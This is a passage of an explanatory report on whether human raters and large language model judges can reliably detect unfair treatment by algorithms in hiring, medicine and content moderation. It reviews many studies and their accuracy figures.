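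In 1,000 pairs like those in the test, people would want equal treatment for 788. The model would classify 684 of these correctly, but only 99 of the other 212. Its total of 783 correct answers is slightly below the 788 it would get by always answering "treat alike", and when it answers that a pair need not be treated alike, it is wrong about half the time. If a screen used this model to decide which cases of unequal treatment to flag, and the error rates stayed the same, it would miss 13% of the cases that people object to and flag 53% of those they don't. Newer language models may do better, but these are the most direct measurements from any of the projects of how well a model predicts fairness verdicts on unseen cases.

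The predictions also made little difference when Dorner and colleagues used them to filter training data. They discarded pairs of comments that the model predicted didn't need equal treatment, then trained a toxicity classifier to treat the remaining pairs alike. The classifier gave equal treatment to 97.4% of the pairs that people had said needed it, compared with 96.5% without the filter, a difference within the margin of error. The filter seemed to help only after the researchers added 10,000 deliberately mismatched pairs, each containing a toxic comment and a harmless one.

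The labels were also unreliable. The researchers collected two more opinions on each of 500 doubtful pairs that both a single worker and the model had marked "treat alike", and the majority overturned 47% of those labels. They caution against using the labels directly to evaluate high-stakes systems, because participants often disagreed and were neither experts nor the people affected.

Recent work has concentrated on asking people better questions. People find it hard to put a number on how similar two applicants are, so in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask them whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k. They use the answers to learn a Mahalanobis distance, √((xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀM(xᵢ − xⱼ)), where the matrix M determines how much each characteristic counts. If M gives experience a weight of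 4 and age a weight of 0, two applicants who differ by one year of experience are 2 units apart, whatever their ages. They prove that their algorithm converges quickly to the true M if all the answers follow a single M, with random errors that are most common when j and k are about equally similar to i. This condition fails when people disagree about whether age should count, because no single M then describes all their judgments.

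In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asks raters which people are similar and how large a gap between their scores is acceptable. An employer can use the answers to work out how much its system would have to change. If raters accept a gap of 0.1 between two similar applicants, and the system scores them 0 and 0.4, the smallest correction moves each score by 0.15.

Uncertainty about the raters' standard makes corrections larger. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One possible standard treats the first person as similar to the second and the third as similar to the fourth. Another treats the second as similar to the third. Both allow similar people's scores to differ by at most 1/6. The system can meet either standard without moving any score by more than 1/12. If nobody knows which standard the raters hold, the system has to meet both, and some scores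 must move by 1/4. A few questions about who is similar could therefore spare the employer most of the changes. Questions about the exact size of acceptable gaps help less for the effort they take. In the worst cases that Shah analyzes, the number of such questions needed for a nearly minimal correction grows with the square of the number of people.

Comparisons between individuals can also miss serious unfairness between groups. Shah notes that if raters compare people only with others in the same community, a system could score everyone in one community 0 and everyone in another 1 without breaking any rule drawn from those comparisons. If an employer's raters compared men only with men and women only with women, their judgments would not reveal a pay gap between the sexes. Missing comparisons are common enough that *FairExpand* (2025) proposes a method for data in which similarity is known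 for only some pairs.

Learning a similarity measure assumes that people object when similar individuals are treated differently. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) found in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* that people object much less than the theory would predict. They showed 234 Americans 14 pairs of real defendants with closely matching criminal histories. In each pair, a model had classified one defendant as low-risk and the other as high-risk. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. Participants who saw only the criminal histories called the opposite classifications fair 54% of the time. When participants also saw the defendants' race, age or sex, the figure was between 54% and 58%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

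Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should include age and sex but ignore race. They base this on participants' written comments and American law; the ratings don't establish it. The ratings do show that these participants either cared about small differences that the measure treated as negligible or accepted that a cutoff has to fall somewhere. In either case, a screen that flagged every pair of nearly identical people with different outcomes would often flag decisions that most people accept.

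### Letting one person audit a whole system

Pooling raters' answers can hide an objection that only a few of them would raise. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues therefore model one person at a time. Their web tool, IndieLabel, lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, a program that publishers use to detect toxic comments. In an audit, as described in Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", with extra examples near the borderline. The tool then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts the user's ratings for a much larger collection. The user picks a topic, looks through comments on which Perspective disagrees with the predicted ratings, and assembles a report for the developers. The audit takes about half an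 hour.

Twenty ratings are enough because the tool uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations. Perspective's training data include the separate ratings of many individuals. If a user's 20 answers resemble those of certain earlier raters, the tool can use those raters' other ratings to estimate how the user would rate new comments.

Seventeen people tried the tool. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention, such as Perspective's failure to catch veiled hate speech and its tendency to flag slurs that marginalized groups have reclaimed. They also disagreed with one another about some topics, and developers using the tool must decide whose view to follow. Some apparent disagreements between a user and Perspective will be errors in the tool's predictions of the user's judgments. Users can catch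 these errors because they read the comments before reporting them, but a screen that ran unattended would lack that check.

Lam has suggested adapting the method to a company's model for rating job applicants. The main obstacle is that the company would first need a large set of fairness ratings in which many people judged overlapping sets of applicants, with a record of who gave each rating. The technique may also need replacing. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of predicting individual raters' toxicity scores and found a neural-network version of collaborative filtering to be of limited use. Adding the raters' past answers, demographic details and survey responses improved the other two methods.

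Later projects have focused more on helping users investigate than on predicting their labels. Deng et al. (2025) built WeAudit, a system that guides users toward findings that developers can act on. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a tool that collects a community's everyday exchanges with language models and users' accounts of what went well or badly. Recruitment is still a weakness. According to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, practitioners tend to recruit user-auditors from crowdworking platforms, which may not produce the most useful audits.

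### Checking a computed score against people

It may be cheaper to compute a bias score without human labels, and collect only enough judgments to see whether the score agrees with them. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, did this for a toxicity classifier and for a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. Their score measures how sharply the output responds to small changes in words that carry information about gender:

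P = wᵀJv

Each entry in the matrix J is the size of the change in one output per unit of change in one input. The weights w average over the outputs, and the weights v concentrate on the gendered inputs. In a basic version, v covers a fixed list of words such as "she" and "he". In the best version, a second model trained to predict gender from the text sets v, so a word like "volleyball" counts if it appears mostly in texts about women. The score P is related to individual fairness. If the outputs for any two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs, neither P nor any entry in J exceeds L.

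Mechanical Turk workers judged whether outputs from two classifiers, one for occupations and one for toxicity, were biased. They judged 900 outputs from each, all of them classification errors, because the researchers expected errors to contain more bias. The best score's correlation with the workers' majority verdicts was 0.441 for occupations and 0.374 for toxicity. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 19% and 14% of the variation in verdicts. A simpler score, which swaps "she" for "he" and records how much the output changes, had correlations of 0.326 and 0.214.

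The verdicts themselves are part of the problem. The three workers who judged each output agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 for occupations and 0.47 for toxicity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions also defined bias and gave examples, such as labeling a woman with 25 years in data analytics a nurse, so the verdicts partly reflect what the researchers told the workers to look for.

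Krishna and colleagues advise using the score only to compare models, because its absolute value is hard to interpret. An employer could use it to choose which of two résumé classifiers is less sensitive to gender, but would still need human judgments to decide how high a score should trigger a review of the case.

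## Can a large language model stand in for human raters?

Every method in the previous section depends on answers from people, which are slow and expensive to collect. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, might supply them instead. An employer could prompt the model by describing a case in ordinary words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and asking whether the case looks fair. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Or the employer could fine-tune the model by continuing its training on cases that people have already judged, until its answers resemble theirs.

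Either route would make screening cheap. An LLM judge needs human answers only to check its own, and a fine-tuned model needs only one sample of them for training. The employer could switch from screening salaries to screening loans by rewriting the prompt instead of recruiting a new panel. *First-person fairness in chatbots* used a language model to rate bias across millions of chatbot conversations, and independent human annotations supported the ratings. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot answer they preferred. Models have done much worse at predicting whether people will find an outcome fair.

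### Seven models divide a pirate treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It compares 150 people's answers from an earlier experiment on sharing goods with the answers of seven models given the same questions in the same order. The respondent plays one of four pirates who have found ten items. In one question, the respondent values the whole treasure at $236, receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 in total, and must say whether this share is acceptable. The share is worth more than a quarter of the treasure ($59), but the respondent can't see whether another pirate did better. Other versions show everyone's bundles, or offer a swap with another pirate and count keeping one's own bundle as judging it fair. Each person answered ten questions, giving 1,500 answers to 372 different questions.

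The models matched individual answers between 55% and 67% of the time. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning did no better. Phi-4, one of the smallest, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored highest at 67%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored lowest at 55%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the seven, reached 61%.

No model could match everyone, because people disagree with each other and are not always consistent themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that held for yes-or-no questions about fairness, even a perfect model of one person could match at most about 85% of that person's answers. A screen is meant to predict the majority label, however, not each individual's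 answer. The models did better on that measure, giving the most common human answer for 60% to 82% of questions, but many of those majorities were narrow because only about four people answered each question.

Most of the models also applied stricter thresholds than people did. The table shows how often people and three of the models judged a share fair, grouped by the standard the division met. In the last three rows, the respondent's share fell short of one of the stricter standards above.

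| Standard met | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free: nobody prefers another's bundle | 81% | 82% | 97% | 100% |
| Proportional: everyone gets at least a quarter of the value | 66% | 58% | 64% | 47% |
| Proportional after adding one item | 48% | 42% | 21% | 1% |
| Maximin: at least what one could secure by making four piles and taking the worst | 46% | 42% | 19% | 1% |
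| Envy-free after removing one item from the envied bundle | 39% | 34% | 22% | 4% |

When items can't be split, a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist, so somebody has to accept an approximation. A screen that used GPT-5.6 Terra's standard would flag almost every compromise, including many that nearly half of people accept.

Agreement was highest where people agreed with one another, which for GPT-5.6 Terra is mostly a result of how uniform its answers were. It accepted every envy-free division, so it matched the 81% of human answers that did the same. It rejected nearly all the maximin divisions, which 46% of human answers accepted, so it could match only about 54%. DeepSeek-70B's acceptance rates were within eight points of people's in every row, but it matched individual answers only 63% of the time, so a builder who checked only the overall rates would have overestimated how well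 it imitates people.

Changing the question moved some models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. On comparable divisions, people accepted 80% of shares when they saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw everyone's. With the same change, Phi-4's rate rose from 36% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 33% to 19%. Replacing "is it acceptable?" with an offer to swap lowered people's rate from 73% to 31% but raised DeepSeek-R1's from 25% to 46%.

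Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models to find out why. When the prompt showed a model only its own bundle, its reasoning usually compared that bundle with a quarter of the total. When the prompt offered a swap, the reasoning mostly concerned the model's own payoff, unless the division was envy-free. An employer who words a prompt for an LLM judge may therefore choose a fairness metric without realizing it.

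The setting mattered less. Most results barely changed when the pirates became siblings or competitors, but there were exceptions. When Phi-4 saw only its own bundle, it accepted every proportional share of treasure but only 27% of proportional shares of disaster relief supplies.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to hiring or medicine. The human answers come from one dataset, mostly from the United States and Canada. The questions leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, which make up much of what people argue about in those fields. The respondents also judged their own shares, whereas a screen would normally predict how outsiders judge the treatment of someone else.

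### Models as outside judges

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave the outsider's role to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They told the models to divide objects "fairly" among several people, typically 15 objects among five. The divisions reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value but created a lot of envy. On average, the most envious person valued their own bundle at 17% to 36% of somebody else's, even after an item was removed from the other bundle. A standard algorithm eliminated this kind of envy and still reached 86% of the highest possible value.

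These models tolerated far more envy as dividers than the models in *Fair Like Us?* did as recipients, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. Cookson and colleagues also told the models to answer without showing reasoning. Giving each object to whoever values it most takes little calculation, while avoiding envy requires comparing whole bundles, so some of the apparent preference for total value may come from a failure to calculate. The study had no human comparison group.

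They advise stating the desired criterion as a mathematical problem and leaving out the word "fairness". With that prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini kept to the criterion even when this reduced the total value, but Claude did not. This is useful to an employer who has already chosen a metric. However, a model that follows a formula no longer predicts what people think, and ordinary software can calculate the formula more reliably.

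### What fine-tuning learned from the pirates

Fine-tuning a model on human answers should correct its standards. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B on 1,190 of the human answers and tested both on the other 310, which concerned new divisions. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common human answer to each question.

| Question, and what the respondent sees | Phi-4 before → after | Gemma before → after | Most common answer |
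|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? Own bundle | 55.7% → 78.7% | 32.8% → 70.5% | 88.5% |
| Acceptable? All bundles | 27.4% → 79.5% | 79.5% → 79.5% | 84.9% |
| Acceptable? All bundles and others' values | 5.7% → 64.2% | 37.7% → 64.2% | 79.2% |
| Swap? All bundles | 80.6% → 88.1% | 70.1% → 16.4% | 88.1% |
| Swap? All bundles and others' values | 60.7% → 53.6% | 58.2% → 17.9% | 66.1% |

Phi-4's average rose from 46% to 73%, but much of the gain does not reflect better judgment. On the "acceptable?" questions with all bundles visible, it went from mostly answering "No" to always answering "Yes", so its scores of 79.5% and 64.2% are just the shares of human answers that were "Yes". Gemma finished with identical scores on those questions, so it probably did the same. A screen built on such a model would never flag anything, so its sensitivity would be zero even with an accuracy of nearly 80%.

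On the swap questions, Gemma lost 54 percentage points in one version and 40 in the other. Phi-4 gained about five correct answers in one and lost about four in the other, which amounts to no change. The scores in the last column are too high to be a fair target, because they compare the most common answer with the answers of the same few people who produced it. If four people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, their most common answer would still match 69% of their answers on average.

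Scoring by accuracy encourages this collapse onto the most common answer. Suppose that 80% of people accept a division. A model that always answers "Yes" matches 80% of them, while a model that answers "Yes" at random 80% of the time matches only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Having a model always output its most likely answer can have the same effect. Han and colleagues did this where possible in their main comparison. If they tested the fine-tuned models in the same way, a model that had correctly learned that 64% of people accept a division would still answer "Yes" every time. The builder of a screen could instead record the probability the model assigns to "Yes", which would at least show whether the model distinguishes one division from another.

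The collapse isn't inherent to fine-tuning, according to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question coincide, which is the 68% in the example above. They fine-tuned four small models on responses from three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave coinciding answers between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough survey responses, all four came close to the human level. The researchers also prove that

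|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where p and q are the human and model distributions of answers, C is the probability that two answers coincide, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions that Li and colleagues used for residual plots. As a model's distribution approaches the human one, the variety of its answers must approach the human level too.

A model's answers can match each other as often as people's answers do and still get the majority view wrong. If 80% of people accept a division and a model says "Yes" 20% of the time, two people's answers will match 68% of the time, and so will two of the model's. More data could fix the collapse, and Han and colleagues attribute their result to the small dataset rather than to fine-tuning in general. A developer would still have to check that the model's answers vary on the same cases that divide people.

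### Recognizing a verdict and reaching one

LLM judges can be almost perfect at the simpler job of identifying whom a reply favors. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications and different demographics, such as two technicians competing for one interview slot. They asked six models who was likely to get the better outcome (a descriptive question) and who should get it (a normative one). A separate LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, recorded whether each reply favored the candidate from the historically privileged group, the other candidate, or neither.

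A human annotator coded 720 of the replies without seeing Claude's labels. The annotator and Claude agreed on 98.8% of them, with a nearly perfect kappa of 0.978. Only two disagreements were about which candidate the reply favored, and nearly all the others were about whether it favored anyone. A judge model from another company agreed with Claude about equally well, with a kappa of 0.985. The annotator was one of the researchers and knew their hypotheses, but that matters less when it is so clear how a reply should be labeled.

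A reply that recommends the second technician contains the information the judge needs, so any careful reader would record the same answer. A description of a pirate's share, however, contains no fact that settles whether the share is acceptable. The kappa of 0.978 is therefore evidence that a model can identify which side a text takes, but very little evidence about whether it can predict people's sense of fairness. Han and colleagues also used LLM judges on a task of intermediate difficulty, identifying the fairness criterion in a model's written reasoning. Two judges chose the same criterion 77.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.70. They disagreed partly because the reasoning often used a criterion without naming it.

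Bhargava and colleagues also found that models can do badly when they have to reach the verdict themselves. When forced to choose between two identical candidates, all six models tended to favor the one listed first in the prompt. An employer who asks a model which of two applicants received worse treatment should therefore ask twice, with the order reversed the second time.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers looked for hidden biases in language models by altering details in texts about hiring, loans and university admissions. Another model, the judge, rated from 1 to 5 how cleanly each alteration tested a single idea. Replacing an Ivy League university with a community college, for example, was a poor test of bias about prestige because it also changed the level of the degree. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs of texts and came within one point of the judge on 80% of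 them, and on 76% of the hiring pairs. This is a modest success, because the sample contained equal numbers of each of the judge's ratings and always answering 3 would have come within one point on 60%. The judge was also rating the quality of an experiment, not whether an applicant had a fair chance.

These results suggest a limited use for LLM judges in a screen. An LLM could read thousands of interview reports and record which of two finalists the manager preferred, or whether each report mentions the applicant's age. People could then decide whether the resulting pattern is fair.

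### Biased language in medical notes

A medical study tested more directly whether models can recognize bias. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) collected 1,015 snippets from childbirth notes at a New York hospital, each centered on a loaded word such as "noncompliant" or "pleasant". Clinicians labeled every snippet as stigmatizing, privileging or neutral. The researchers scored models by F1, averaged over the three labels. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

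A prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.34. Pointing out the loaded word raised its score to 0.78, and better instructions with worked examples raised it to 0.84. A similar model with medical training reached 0.87. Fine-tuning did better still. The best score, 0.96, came from GatorTron, a medical language model that has only 345 million parameters and needs far less computing power to run.

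GatorTron learned this from about 600 snippets, half as many examples as Han and colleagues used with little success, so dataset size can't fully explain the collapse. The clinicians largely agreed on the labels, and their instructions settled many cases in advance. For instance, a snippet was neutral if the word described someone other than the patient. The pirate data often contained conflicting answers to the same question, and none of the reasons was visible in the text.

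The advantage of fine-tuning nearly disappeared on notes from other specialties at a Boston hospital. GatorTron's score fell to 0.66 and the best prompted model's to 0.62, a difference within the margin of error. Whether a word is insulting can depend on the department. "Difficult" is harmless in "difficult extraction", which describes a delivery, but insulting in "difficult historian", which means a patient who gives a poor account of their illness. A hospital would probably need labels from each of its specialties, and perhaps from patients too, since Landi and colleagues collected only clinicians' reactions.

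Evidence from other medical tasks is also mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Researchers seldom check whether LLM judges used in medicine are biased. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 3 of 49 studies formally assessed equity.

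There is good reason to check a large language model for bias before using it in place of human raters. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), stigmatizing language in medical notes shifted the recommendations of all nine leading models toward less intensive care. A hospital that used one of them to detect such language would be relying on a model that the language can sway. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) collected more than 4 million ratings from 19 models and found that 18 rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. When the texts contained Asian names, 17 models rated them as more intelligent and 18 rated them as less confident.

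An employer could remove names before a judge rates individual interview reports, although other clues to race or sex may remain. The employer can't hide race when asking the judge whether the company treats Black applicants worse than white ones, because the judge needs to know each applicant's race to answer. The employer could instead swap the groups' labels, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the judge reports a larger or smaller problem.

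## Which biases do human raters miss?

A model that imitated people perfectly would also miss every bias that people miss. Most people know that automated systems can be biased, but knowing this doesn't always help them recognize bias when they encounter it. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (Talukdar and Salmani, 2026) reports a survey of 100 students, most of them men, at a Canadian university. Of these students, 89% agreed that AI can be biased, but only 41% said they had experienced such bias themselves, and 37% weren't sure. A survey can't establish whether the unsure students had overlooked anything, but researchers can test whether people overlook a bias by planting one in an experiment and then asking about it.

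### Happy white faces and sad Black faces

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar planted biases in the training photographs of a prototype program that classifies facial expressions. Across three online experiments, 769 people judged whether versions of the program treated every racial group equally. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the designs. In one experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so the program could learn to use skin color to predict emotion. In another, participants might see only white faces in both categories. The last experiment compared five collections: happy white and sad Black faces, sad white and happy Black faces, all white faces, all Black faces, and a mix in which race was unrelated to emotion.

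Most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias. Sundar said he was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

The last experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They seem to have reacted to an unflattering portrayal of their own group. Being better at spotting bias doesn't quite explain the result, because they should then also have objected to happy Black and sad white faces, which would lead the program to misread white people in the same way. Nor does general suspicion quite fit, since they should then have objected to all five collections. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) reports a compatible finding, that stereotypes and harm affect perceptions of discrimination through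 different mechanisms.

Suppose a builder trained a screening model on the answers, using the majority answer for each collection as its label. A collection in which one race supplies the happy faces and another the sad ones would get the label "not biased", and so would a collection with no Black faces, because a majority vote discards the answers of the people who noticed the bias. The balanced collection would get the same label, so the model could not learn the difference between them. It would learn to pass all three, and it would score well on a test of how accurately it predicts people's answers. Counting the happy and sad faces of each race would work better, if somebody had recorded the race of the person in each photograph.

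The question may have made the task harder than necessary. A participant could see that every happy face was white without working out that the program would then misjudge Black people. Asking only what the photographs showed might have produced better answers, but someone would still have had to decide which patterns matter.

Participants were much more responsive to errors. When they saw the program read white faces correctly and misread Black ones, they judged it by those results and ignored the training data. But showing raters a system's mistakes instead of its data works only if the mistakes appear in the test. A program that ignores expressions and calls every white face happy and every Black face sad would make no errors on 100 happy white faces and 100 sad Black faces. It would get half wrong on 200 photographs divided equally among happy white, sad white, happy Black and sad Black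 faces. Developers often test a program on examples held back from its training collection. If that collection contained only happy white faces and sad Black faces, raters would see no errors.

### Finding the worst-treated group on a dashboard

People do better when software has already calculated how each group fares. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard the researchers designed with human resources (HR) staff. It displays the results of a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency so they would know the right answers. For each group, the dashboard shows four fairness metrics, including the impact ratio, and combines them into an overall score.

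The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose an attribute they considered important and tried to identify the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70, 42 were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The remaining 14 were wrong, but most of their answers were too vague to count, and only four people named the wrong group. Among the 46 who clearly named a group, 91% were right.

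People who spent longer on the task were more likely to find the disadvantaged group, which may mean that extra time helps or that careful people take longer. Job seekers did about as well as HR employees, and years of HR experience made no difference. Scores on a test of how well people understood the dashboard and its metrics did not predict success either. The median score was 40% beforehand and 43% afterwards. People's belief that they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with their previous familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their actual understanding (0.26).

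Verheyden and colleagues attribute this to the dashboard showing the lowest-scoring groups at a glance. A person can point to the worst score without knowing what it measures. The metrics are easy to confuse. The researchers themselves call it a mistake to believe that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair, and write that it means the opposite. But the belief is correct by their own definition, in which values below 0.8 suggest discrimination.

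Like the plots in the Oklahoma State pilot, this display requires a record of each person's group. An employer with such records can sort the groups by score, so it does not need raters to find the lowest-scoring one, or a model to imitate those raters. People could contribute more by choosing which attributes and metrics matter, and the dashboard lets them adjust the weight of each metric. For very small groups, the dashboard shows only the group's name, its size and a note that there is not enough data, so raters cannot see how those people fared.

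In an older experiment, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, participants studied the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an imaginary company that underpaid one sex relative to its qualifications. They easily detected the discrimination when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but found it harder to detect when the better-qualified sex earned more.

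Suppose each point on a scale of qualifications is worth $5,000 a year. Men in one department average six points and earn $50,000. Women there average eight points, so they should earn $60,000. If they earn $48,000, anyone can see that the better-qualified group earns less. If they earn $52,000, they are still underpaid by $8,000, but nothing looks wrong because they earn more than the men. A screen trained on people's reactions to such figures would probably learn to flag the first kind of case and miss the second, even though the second can cost people nearly as much.

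### One medical algorithm, three charts

Raters who read a chart correctly can still reach the wrong verdict if it shows the wrong variable. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program, while a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The algorithm does not use race as an input. The score predicts the patient's medical costs, on the assumption that patients with high costs are the ones who need help.

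The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. Someone who wanted to check the algorithm for racial bias could draw at least three charts from the figures that Obermeyer and colleagues report:

| What the chart compares | Black patients | White patients | What a rater might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected automatically | about 4.5% | about 2.8% | Bias against white patients |
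| Costs the following year, at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 | No bias |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of risk | 4.8 | 3.8 | Bias against Black patients |

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically (roughly the top 3%). White patients were therefore selected at about 0.6 times the rate of Black patients, an impact ratio well below the customary 0.8. But Black patients in the sample were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients. A program for people with complex health needs should select them at a higher rate, and readers can't tell from the chart of selection rates whether it selects enough of them.

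On the cost chart, the lines for Black and white patients nearly coincide, because the algorithm predicts costs about equally well for both groups. The problem appears on the illness chart, where Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white one to qualify for the same help.

The two charts differ because illness costs less when people receive less care. Black patients' medical care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They estimated the effect on the program by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker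 Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

If raters saw only the cost chart, they would correctly answer that the groups look alike, and a model trained on their answers would learn to pass the algorithm. Reading the chart more carefully wouldn't help, and neither would a statistical test on the same variable. Someone has to suspect that cost is a poor measure of need, obtain diagnoses and laboratory results, and chart those instead. Raters may not think to ask for that chart. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) found that people judging discrimination overlook information that they could infer but haven't been given explicitly.

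Doctors did little to correct the bias either, although they received information from patients' medical records when deciding whom to enroll. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Doctors did not fully control enrollment, which also depended on eligibility rules and other administrative factors. Even so, their expertise and access to the records were not enough to correct a bias that is visible only by comparing many patients.

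### What a single case can't reveal

Many proposals for collecting human judgments show raters one decision at a time, but some biases cannot be detected from a single case.

The simplest example of a bias that raters miss is a small difference in selection rates. Suppose a hiring model selects 40% of men and 36% of equally qualified women. A rater who reads one rejected woman's application can hardly tell whether the model would have accepted a man with the same record, because it rejects most men too. An auditor would need the results for about 2,300 men and 2,300 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard test at the 5% threshold. At a company that receives tens of thousands of applications, the gap could still affect hundreds of people.

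People can't see even a large difference from only one example. Before their survey, Talukdar and Salmani had an older version of ChatGPT write 40 stories about a day in the life of each of nine kinds of worker, without mentioning gender in the prompts. The construction worker was male in 38 of the 40 stories, and the nurse was female in 36. Yet nobody could reasonably call one story about a male construction worker biased. The doctor was male in 27 stories, and the researchers doubt that a casual user would find this milder imbalance alarming.

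Raters can also miss bias in proxies, which are measurements that stand in for something else, as medical costs stood in for illness. A patient's file may show several chronic conditions and modest bills, but a rater can't tell from it whether the patient needed little care or couldn't get it. Similarly, Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that a person's number of previous offenses can reflect racial bias in policing. That number looks relevant in a bail file, and because the respondents in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study based their judgments mainly on relevance, raters like them would probably approve of using it.

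Raters also can't tell from a single case who is missing from the data. In the experiment with only white faces, each photograph was unobjectionable on its own. In hiring, people can be left out before anyone applies. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a city are suited to a job, and a recommendation program shows the vacancy to 500 of the men and 100 of the women. If they all apply and the employer hires one in five from each group, it hires 100 men and 20 women. The impact ratio is 1 among applicants but 0.2 among everyone suited to the job. The employer has no record of the 900 women who never saw the vacancy, so neither a rater nor a formula can find the problem without a count from outside the company.

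A screen has a chance of detecting these biases only if it has information about whole groups, such as rates, comparisons at equal need, and the makeup of the population the data should represent. Adding more raters would not help, since they would all lack this information.

### Raters who judge their own decisions

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that people see less bias in their own decisions than in identical decisions attributed to an algorithm. Managers may therefore miss bias in their own past hiring decisions, even though they know the jobs and might be convenient for employers to ask.

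Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first of nine experiments, which together had more than 6,000 participants. Participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. Each listing had an average star rating and a host whose name was distinctively African American or white. The researchers then explained how a host's race might bias such ratings, showed participants a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was that bias had influenced them. Some participants saw their own ratings labeled as their own, while others saw their own ratings labeled as an algorithm's. Participants perceived more bias when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm than when they knew the ratings were their own. They perceived about as much bias when they thought another person had made the ratings as when they thought an algorithm had.

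Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves by what they remember thinking and others by results. Someone who invites only men to speak on a panel may remember never considering gender, while the audience sees only men. This suggests that model builders should remove names from past decisions and avoid asking managers to rate their own.

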